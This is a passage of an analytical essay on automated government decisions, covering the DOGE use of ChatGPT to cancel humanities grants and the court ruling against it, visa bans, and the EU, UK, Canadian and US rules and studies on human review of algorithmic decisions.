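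In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in three days. Presidential orders had told agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's office that was supposed to advise agencies on saving money, sent two staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience in government or in judging humanities projects.

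The selection began with people. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Fox separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

He then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated as not applicable. He pasted in each short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation in less than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term.

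The results were often absurd. ChatGPT connected DEI with a whaling museum's new exhibition, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also classified a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as related to DEI, but not one on veterans in West Texas.

Judge Colleen McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's answers. Fox and Cavanaugh had not read the grant applications, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had overruled a "Yes" and kept the grant. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but he had copied them into the lists he used to choose which grants to end.

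Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, held the legal authority over the grants. He read some of the explanations, without knowing that ChatGPT had written them, and saw that they did not make sense. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They drafted the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom, and sent them from outside NEH's official email system.

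McDonald later testified that he had made the final decision. McMahon did not believe him, partly because he couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't. She held that DOGE had made the decision and that Congress had given it no power to do so.

The check inside the agency worked at first, because McDonald, who had authority there, noticed the errors and objected, but he did not refuse. Fox had told him that DOGE was under "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that the White House had not pressed them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald therefore gave way to two young men who claimed powerful backing, which could have happened without any software.

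ChatGPT didn't save them much work either. Fox submitted fewer than 1,200 descriptions, which he and Cavanaugh could have read in about half a week at two minutes each. They also did little selecting, sparing only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden and putting roughly 1,477 on their cancellation lists. The government ended 1,057 grants as DEI and several hundred more without that label, so a "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection. Ascher writes that DOGE based the termination of all of the 1,400-plus grants on ChatGPT's output, which gives the software a larger role than the judgment does.

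ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons. NEH's own staff had read these grants and seen no link with DEI, but ChatGPT produced one for hundreds of them. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed from the repeated requests what its users wanted. That is speculation, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". The wording of the question is enough to explain many of the answers, since almost any humanities project has at least a loose connection to some group's history or culture.

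These reasons don't seem to have persuaded anyone who had doubts. Fox already wanted to end the grants, and McDonald thought poorly of the explanations he read. The government relied on the machine mainly afterwards, when it argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations could use the same excuse. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

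The grantees won on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment, because they penalised views the government disliked and grants it associated with the previous president. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by singling out projects for their connection with race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. They also exceeded DOGE's powers. All three grounds would have applied even if Fox had used only his list of search words.

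The judgment doesn't settle whether an agency with the necessary power and a lawful aim may cancel a grant because of a language model's output. The grantees had also argued that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but McMahon did not decide that claim, which would have tested ChatGPT's reasoning most directly. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders suggesting that many suits brought under the Act over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the government and can't order it to reverse a policy. It was also unclear whether DOGE counted as an "agency" under the Act, since the government had called it a purely advisory body in other cases.

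These are legal grey holes of the kind Engstrom has in mind. The usual law for reviewing agencies might not have applied to DOGE, whatever tools its staff used. The grantees succeeded because the Constitution applied anyway and because DOGE had no statutory power over the grants. If NEH's chair had freely chosen to end the same grants for a reason that did not penalise anyone's views, such as saving money, the grantees would have had a much harder case.

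The remedy was substantial but slow. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), McMahon provisionally blocked the terminations in July 2025. The final order came thirteen months after the letters and requires the government to withdraw them, but not to pay the money immediately. Because the order comes from a single trial court, it doesn't bind other judges.

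### Refusing visas by nationality

In January 2026 the US State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, nearly 40 per cent of the world's countries. It classed these nationals as at high risk of depending on public money in the United States. The Secretary of State told the department's employees to stop, and they did so almost overnight, without any algorithm scoring the applicants.

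American courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal of a single applicant, but a federal court in New York reviewed the suspension and declared it unlawful on 28 August 2026. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the court found that the policy violated immigration law, that the Secretary had exceeded his authority, and that the policy took over decisions the statute gives to consular officers.

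When the alert appeared, the government could still appeal or ask a higher court to suspend the ruling. The State Department could also issue new instructions that avoided the faults the court had found.

The rival explanation does not fit this case well. With or without a computer, refusing everyone in a category takes less effort than deciding each application, because officials no longer have to consider individual applicants. The suspension also needed the cooperation of consular staff around the world. A large human workforce can be a check on an unlawful order, but this one took effect at once.

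It also shows how heavily review depends on the form a decision takes. The court could examine the policy because the department had announced a general rule. If senior officials had privately encouraged consular officers to doubt applicants from the same countries, refusals might have risen almost as much, but each would have looked like one officer's judgment of one person. The applicants would have had almost no way to challenge them.

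The ruling sends them back to those same officers. An applicant whom the ban excluded can now have her own circumstances considered, which is a gain. But the law checked the blanket refusal more effectively than it checks the individual discretion that replaces it.

### Mass decisions that look individual

Governments can refuse people in bulk without software, but a blanket refusal gives everyone the same answer. Software saves the most work when a government wants to give each person a separate answer. Robodebt calculated a different debt for each recipient, and ChatGPT wrote a different reason for each grant. Officials could have done this work by hand, but each extra case would have taken more of their time.

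Calculating each person's result separately can also hide a general rule from the people it harms. The student who receives a bill for a particular sum will naturally suspect a mistake about her own job or payslips. She argues about those, and if she wins, the tribunal cancels her debt. Someone refused a visa under a published ban on her nationality, by contrast, knows that thousands of others have the same complaint. The Australian department's rule stayed hidden for longer because the department said nothing about the cases it lost.

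Officials can hide a general rule in the same way, as happened to the Dutch parents. Each argued with the tax authority about her own invoices and contributions, while the all-or-nothing rule that caused the excessive debts applied to everyone. The rival explanation is therefore right that this sort of decision takes far fewer resources when automated, but officials make such decisions too.

The evidence that software lends decisions undeserved authority is weaker. In the Dutch case, that authority may have influenced staff who received unexplained scores. In the NEH case, the one sceptical official did not know that software was involved, so its reputation can't have swayed him. Fox may have failed to question the answers because of automation bias, but he may equally have been indifferent, since he wanted the grants gone. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give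 officials the same recommendation, sometimes from software and sometimes from a colleague, and compare how often they accepted it from each.

Software can also make an unlawful decision easier to prove. The spreadsheets preserved ChatGPT's explanation for each grant, including explanations that gave a project's connection with Black or Jewish history as the reason for the label. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Fox and Cavanaugh also used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of the messages they and others sent. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the deletions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to withhold evidence.

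A common procedure also helps people sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a very large group of female employees bring a joint discrimination claim, because the company had left pay and promotion to the discretion of local managers. The Court saw no single question whose answer would settle every woman's claim, since so many managers had made separate choices. The NEH grantees could sue as a group because the same few people had used the same process on all of them. It did not matter whether each grant concerned DEI, since the government had ended it on unlawful grounds either way.

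Asylum applicants in Miami, who face judges with very different habits, would find it much harder to show a common cause. In this respect centralised decisions, whether software or a short chain of officials makes them, are easier to review than scattered discretion. But the people affected must first find out how the government decided. The government initially gave the court 27 documents on the NEH terminations, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the grants had been chosen. Its use of ChatGPT became clear only after McMahon rejected that record and the government had to hand over about 3,700 more documents.

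## Whether automated decisions need review rules of their own

The humanities grantees and the Australian welfare recipients won their cases under ordinary law, but the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have adopted rules specifically for decisions made by software. Most of these rules rely on a person to take part in the decision or review it afterwards. Their value depends on how well people catch software's mistakes, and on whether those affected deserve less protection when officials make the same mistakes.

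### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers both companies and public bodies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, where the person explicitly consents, and where EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need the last exception, and Germany and Finland have laws of this kind. If a national law let a program refuse the tenant's claim, her chance of having a person look at it would depend mainly on that law's safeguards. Daly, on Administrative Law Matters, notes that many kinds of safeguard could qualify and concludes that the regulation doesn't constrain public bodies very tightly.

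An agency could exploit the word "solely" by having an official approve every refusal without reading the file. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either of them, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If the same reasoning applies inside a public agency, a model's 70 per cent score could count as the decision on the tenant's claim wherever caseworkers nearly always follow it.

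In a February 2025 ruling on the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can ask how an automated system actually used their data to reach its result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of permitted uses, which would mainly help companies automate decisions about contracts.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone make most serious decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue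 regulations on what that phrase covers. British law now relies less on restricting automation and more on reviewing individual decisions when people ask.

Canada's federal government governs automated decisions through a 2019 internal policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department must first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system's likely effects from level I to level IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The Treasury Board, which issues the Directive, kept this division when it revised the policy in 2023 and again in June 2025.

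Daly objected in 2023 that the Directive is not binding law and provides no sanctions for departments that ignore it. He also doubted that it would catch the worst cases, because its impact rating depends partly on whether a decision's effects are reversible. A government can refund money collected for a false debt, so a scheme like Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. Agencies that use them must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it. People seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision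 were. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect until those duties apply.

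The United States has no comparable statute. According to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman's *United States* (2026), an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office tells federal agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where possible. But nobody can sue to enforce the memo. The previous administration's guidance required agencies to tell people that AI had affected their case, but the memo does not appear to, so an American claimant could be entitled to a human review without knowing it.

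### Whether human oversight works

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software. Fourteen allowed algorithms but stressed that officials could depart from them, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined that term precisely, but they generally called for an official who had the authority to disagree with the system, understood it, and considered other relevant information.

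Green argues that people are poor at reviewing automated decisions. London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but they tend to do so by detaining people whom the tool would release, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make review worse by leading people to trust a wrong recommendation. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

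Green also thinks the job of checking an algorithm's predictions is badly designed. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it expects it to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

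The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child abuse and neglect and staff decide which families to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Engstrom adds that the county withholds the scores from the caseworkers who later visit the homes, so that a high score doesn't influence how they interpret what they see there.

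It is also unclear whether people trust software more than they trust one another. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports experiments on this in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction that they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. In the second, they were more likely to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from.

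The researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Again they found no extra deference to the algorithm, and this time no tendency to favour stereotyped advice. They suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had recently dominated the Dutch news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The decisions were also imagined, without the workload and consequences of real ones. And because the experiments compared software with a human expert, they don't show whether people scrutinised either source enough.

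A team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight more directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Participants made less biased choices with the fairer system, which suggests that correcting the software reduced discrimination more than human oversight did.

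In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, D. James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed an experiment on real court cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk score and recommendation in a randomly chosen share of cases. The information did not make the judge's cash bail decisions measurably more accurate, measured by whether defendants later missed court or faced a new arrest. But relying on the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions. Green's argument that overseers are weaker than the systems they watch therefore fails in at least one court, although the result may not apply to other tools or places.

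These studies give little support to a rule that someone must approve each automated decision, but they don't show that weak review is peculiar to software. The Dutch participants accepted a human expert's advice as readily as an algorithm's, and experienced attorneys who checked draft decisions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals made no measurable difference to later outcomes. A reviewer who sees little besides a finished recommendation may be a weak check, whether a person or software produced it. One remedy Green considers promising is to have the official reach a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation, though this gives up much of the time that automation saves.

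A person who handles a complaint afterwards has a different task, because the complainant can supply new facts. Green doubts that such review helps much either, because many people don't know about it or can't use it, relief may come too late, and the reviewer may be no better at judging the algorithm than anyone else. His first two points are strong, but the last is weaker in a case like the tenant's. Her reviewer can read her employer's letter and decide whether the payment was exceptional, without having to judge the quality of a prediction.

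### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it lets an agency adopt a tool that people would otherwise reject and shifts the blame to the staff who use it. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should receive. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for its staff.

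Something similar happened in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the officers who used it. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

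This is a persuasive account of how an agency can use oversight as an excuse. It is harder to know how often oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools. The Detroit police might have bought the system anyway, and a country that repealed its oversight rule would not necessarily get better software. Officials can also shift blame downwards without an algorithm. For example, a minister can set a target that leaves ten minutes for each claim and then blame a caseworker for not reading the file.

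Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it, which would in effect be a form of systemic review. An agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval.

Review rules for automated decisions would deal with faults that no individual overseer can fix, such as a model that leaves out something the law requires officials to consider. But Engstrom warns against rules that concentrate on the moment before use or after harm, because developers also make important choices in between, as they test and alter a system. A single approval could leave the agency with a report on a version it no longer runs.

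### Canada's visa triage

The Canadian system for sorting visitor visa applications has many of the safeguards that oversight policies recommend. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the system's official documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether each of these applicants is admissible to Canada, and only officers refuse applications. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which is meant to stop the software from influencing them.

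The documents also describe tests for bias, records of changes, and logs of cases where staff overrode the system. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and approved of its simple design, a decision tree that sorts applications through a series of questions. The council also suggested trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The model's official rating is level II, or moderate impact, and the assessment describes its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

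Outsiders can't check much of the department's assessment. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a long answer, and the department has not published many of the supporting documents. The assessment also leaves out which facts determine an application's complexity. Applicants can therefore learn from it that safeguards exist, but not how well they work.

Das and colleagues collected some 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5 per cent of the posts fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. One person wrote about a friend who applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stop on the way to Japan. The refusal letter said he had too little money for the purpose of his trip, although he had reported having C$1,500 for the stop. "Is this not enough?" the writer asked. Others compared bank balances or asked whether a US visa would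 help. An applicant expecting a baby in November did not know whether to apply again for her parents, whose visitor visas the department had refused, or wait until the next year.

These posts show that applicants cannot find answers to their questions in the documents. The people who wrote them are not a representative sample of applicants, since those who are satisfied with a decision have less reason to write about it. They seldom mention the algorithm and complain instead about refusals, vague reasons and long waits. Under the official rules a human officer makes every refusal, so the friend who was refused a transit visa already had the human decision that many oversight laws promise.

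Since 2018, the department has also used Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel, to condense applications into summaries that officers may rely on. Lawyers complained that officers sometimes read these summaries instead of the full files and refused applications in stock phrases. The department replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. If the lawyers are right, a safeguard that applies only when software decides will miss much of what goes wrong, because hurried officers using a spreadsheet give the poor reasons.

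Daly worries that once software has sorted out the easy applications, officers will see mainly difficult ones and may become more suspicious of everyone who is left. A court would probably never learn of this, because judges normally look only at the information that was before the officer. The idea is plausible but untested, and a senior clerk who took all the easy files could have the same effect on his colleagues. Testing it would require comparing refusals of similar applications before and after the software was introduced, which an applicant can't do from her own file.

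### Whether existing law can cope

Coglianese thinks American administrative law needs little change. It has never required officials to explain everything about the instruments they use. An inspector who fines a food company for keeping perishable food too warm must show that the thermometer was accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, he would accept tests of an algorithm's results. He suggests running the algorithm on randomly selected cases that officials also decide in the normal way, and having experts examine the cases where the two disagree.

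Constitutional rules on fair procedure would also allow for automation. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have asked how much is at stake for the person, how much another procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. Coglianese expects software to do well on this test if it makes fewer mistakes than officials and costs less. He adds that software can serve the older aims of administrative law, since it doesn't take bribes or have interests of its own, and its designers must state the agency's objective precisely.

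The thermometer comparison is useful but limited. An inspector can check a doubtful reading with another thermometer, and everyone agrees on what temperature means. But officials may disagree about whether back pay is exceptional, so testing the program against their decisions could reward it for copying their mistakes. Coglianese's panel of experts would help when the program and the officials disagree, but it would miss errors they share. The agency would also need experts to redecide some cases on which both agreed.

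A more basic problem with relying on existing law is that it may allow automated decisions without correcting many of their mistakes. Coglianese shows convincingly that an agency could use software and still meet its legal duties. But the same law allowed a system in which very few disability claimants who lost reached a court, and another in which asylum applicants' chances depended heavily on which judge they drew.

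Courts sometimes deal well with software under ordinary review rules. Daly describes *Barre v Canada* (2022), in which Canada's public safety minister sought to take away two people's refugee status by comparing their photographs with those of Kenyan students. They objected that the comparison probably came from facial recognition software, which is unreliable for Black women. The tribunal dismissed the objection and removed their status. The Federal Court overturned that decision, mostly because the tribunal had not given adequate reasons for refusing to look into the matter.

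But the two refugees knew about the photographs and suspected how the government had matched them. Someone whom software selects for an inspection may never find out that it did. Remedies can also come too late. Daly's example is the algorithm that English regulators used to award school grades during the pandemic. A court could have declared a student's grade unlawful, but it would have been very unlikely to order a university to admit her. He concludes that judicial review needs help from a specialised watchdog, which could examine a system before anyone sues. That argument isn't limited to software.

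### Stricter rules for software or for everyone

Engstrom warns that rules that apply only to software could lead an agency to keep a worse manual method because it attracts less scrutiny. The Social Security Administration, for example, developed a program called Insight that checks its judges' draft decisions for errors. If lawmakers required costly testing of every program but not of every judge, the agency might abandon a tool that helps it review officials.

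Engstrom does not measure how often that warning comes true. The Canadian visa department responded to the demand for explanations by choosing a simpler model rather than returning to sorting every file by hand. This is only one case, and the department may have had other reasons, but it shows that agencies have more than two choices.

Lawmakers would also have to define what the stricter rules cover. New York City's task force on automated decisions spent weeks trying to decide whether Excel spreadsheets counted. A narrow definition would miss crude programs such as Michigan's MiDAS, which did much harm without advanced AI, while a broad one would cover nearly everything a modern office does. As Chinook shows, the need for a definition also gives departments an incentive to call a tool a spreadsheet when they can, because that avoids an argument about AI.

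The alternative is to examine all government decisions more strictly. Engstrom thinks this too has drawbacks, because cautious officials may become even slower, and rich companies are better than poor claimants at using procedural rules. If each of the 750,000 cases that Social Security judges disposed of in 2018 had needed another fifteen minutes of explanation, the extra work would have taken about 187,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred judges. The agency had about 1,500 judges, so it could have managed this, but claimants would have waited longer unless it hired more. A second hearing in every case would have been a much larger burden.

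Defenders of special rules can reply that equal scrutiny is not fair if the risks are unequal. One mistake in a program can affect every similar claim and produce thousands of refusals before anyone notices, and if the model is complex, nobody may be able to explain them. Engstrom grants that one could credibly call the newest machine learning "different in kind" from earlier automation, but he is comparing it with older computers, not with officials.

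The scale, speed and opacity of automated decisions are good reasons to test programs before use, release their first decisions in small batches and audit the results. They don't support requiring an official to approve each result, as most current laws do. Such approval does little about any of the three problems, and an official who takes the job seriously removes much of the benefit of automation.

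Rules could instead depend on what a decision process does, regardless of whether a person or a program carries it out. For example, an agency might have to test any new method, in a program or a checklist, before using it to decide more than 10,000 claims a month. Programs would exceed that threshold more often than clerks, so they would receive more scrutiny without a separate legal category. However, an agency could avoid the rule by splitting one system into several smaller ones, and lawmakers would have little evidence for choosing the threshold.

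American law requires agencies to take public comments only on policies that bind their staff or the public. Engstrom suggests applying this existing test to software. Agencies would then have to take comments on a program that makes decisions or dictates them to staff, but not on one that only offers a score that staff can freely reject. The same test applies to a paper manual, so agencies could not avoid public comments by staying with paper.

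The test has two weaknesses. An agency could evade it by adding an official who may reject the score but never does, the same loophole as in Article 22. The agency would also have to take comments again whenever a change to the program counted as a new rule. Canada's National Research Council endorsed retraining the visa model every three months, and no agency could complete a full public consultation that often. An agency could perhaps consult once on the model's purpose, data and permitted error rate, and let auditors check each new version against them.

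### Reopening *Heckler v. Chaney*

Choosing between special and equal rules is especially hard for enforcement. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts usually do not review an agency's refusal to act, partly on the ground that a refusal gives judges nothing definite to examine. Engstrom and Daniel Ho suggested in 2020 that algorithms change this. If a single program ranks all the complaints an agency receives, a judge could compare its code, settings and results with the statute and ask how often it misses serious violations.

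Engstrom sets out several objections to reopening the case on this ground. The first is that the Court also relied on agencies knowing their own priorities and resources better than judges do. A program might show that the FDA ranks mislabelled execution drugs below contaminated food, but a judge would still have to decide whether that ranking made sensible use of its inspectors.

The rule on who may sue is another obstacle. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest and deport. The Supreme Court held that the states had no standing and repeated that people usually can't contest a prosecution policy if nobody is prosecuting or threatening to prosecute them. Someone harmed by weak enforcement could therefore lose even if *Heckler* no longer applied. A company that the program does select generally has to wait until the enforcement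 case is over before it can challenge its selection in court.

Publishing the program could also defeat its purpose. If the tax authority revealed which features of a return lead to an audit, dishonest taxpayers would avoid them. A court could examine the details in private, but outsiders would have to trust a judge who might not understand the program. If judges agreed to review it, they would probably ask whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. Engstrom thinks they would need to update that test for algorithms, and he is unsure whether judges without technical training could apply it well.

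The remaining objection concerns whether courts should review only decisions that involve software or everyone's decisions. If courts reviewed all refusals to enforce the law, every disappointed complainant could sue. If they reviewed only refusals that involved an algorithm, an agency could avoid review by letting its inspectors decide by hunch, which may be less fair and is harder to check.

Some older appeals court decisions support a middle position. In them, courts were more willing to review an agency's general policy about which violations it would pursue than its refusal to act in a single case. Suppose the FDA's program scored every complaint about a prison as zero. A court could treat that setting as a general policy and decide whether the statute allowed it, without deciding whether the agency should have acted on any particular complaint. It could do the same with a memo telling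 inspectors to ignore prisons.

This approach would not single out software, though it would probably affect software more often, because a program's settings have to be specified, while an inspector's habits may be unwritten. Courts would have to change direction, since later decisions have mostly refused review whenever an agency says it lacked resources. The approach also would not overcome the rule on standing. It would work poorly for a complex model that ranked prison complaints low without any setting that required this. A court would then have to infer the policy from the pattern of results, and the agency could answer that the pattern reflected the strength of the complaints.
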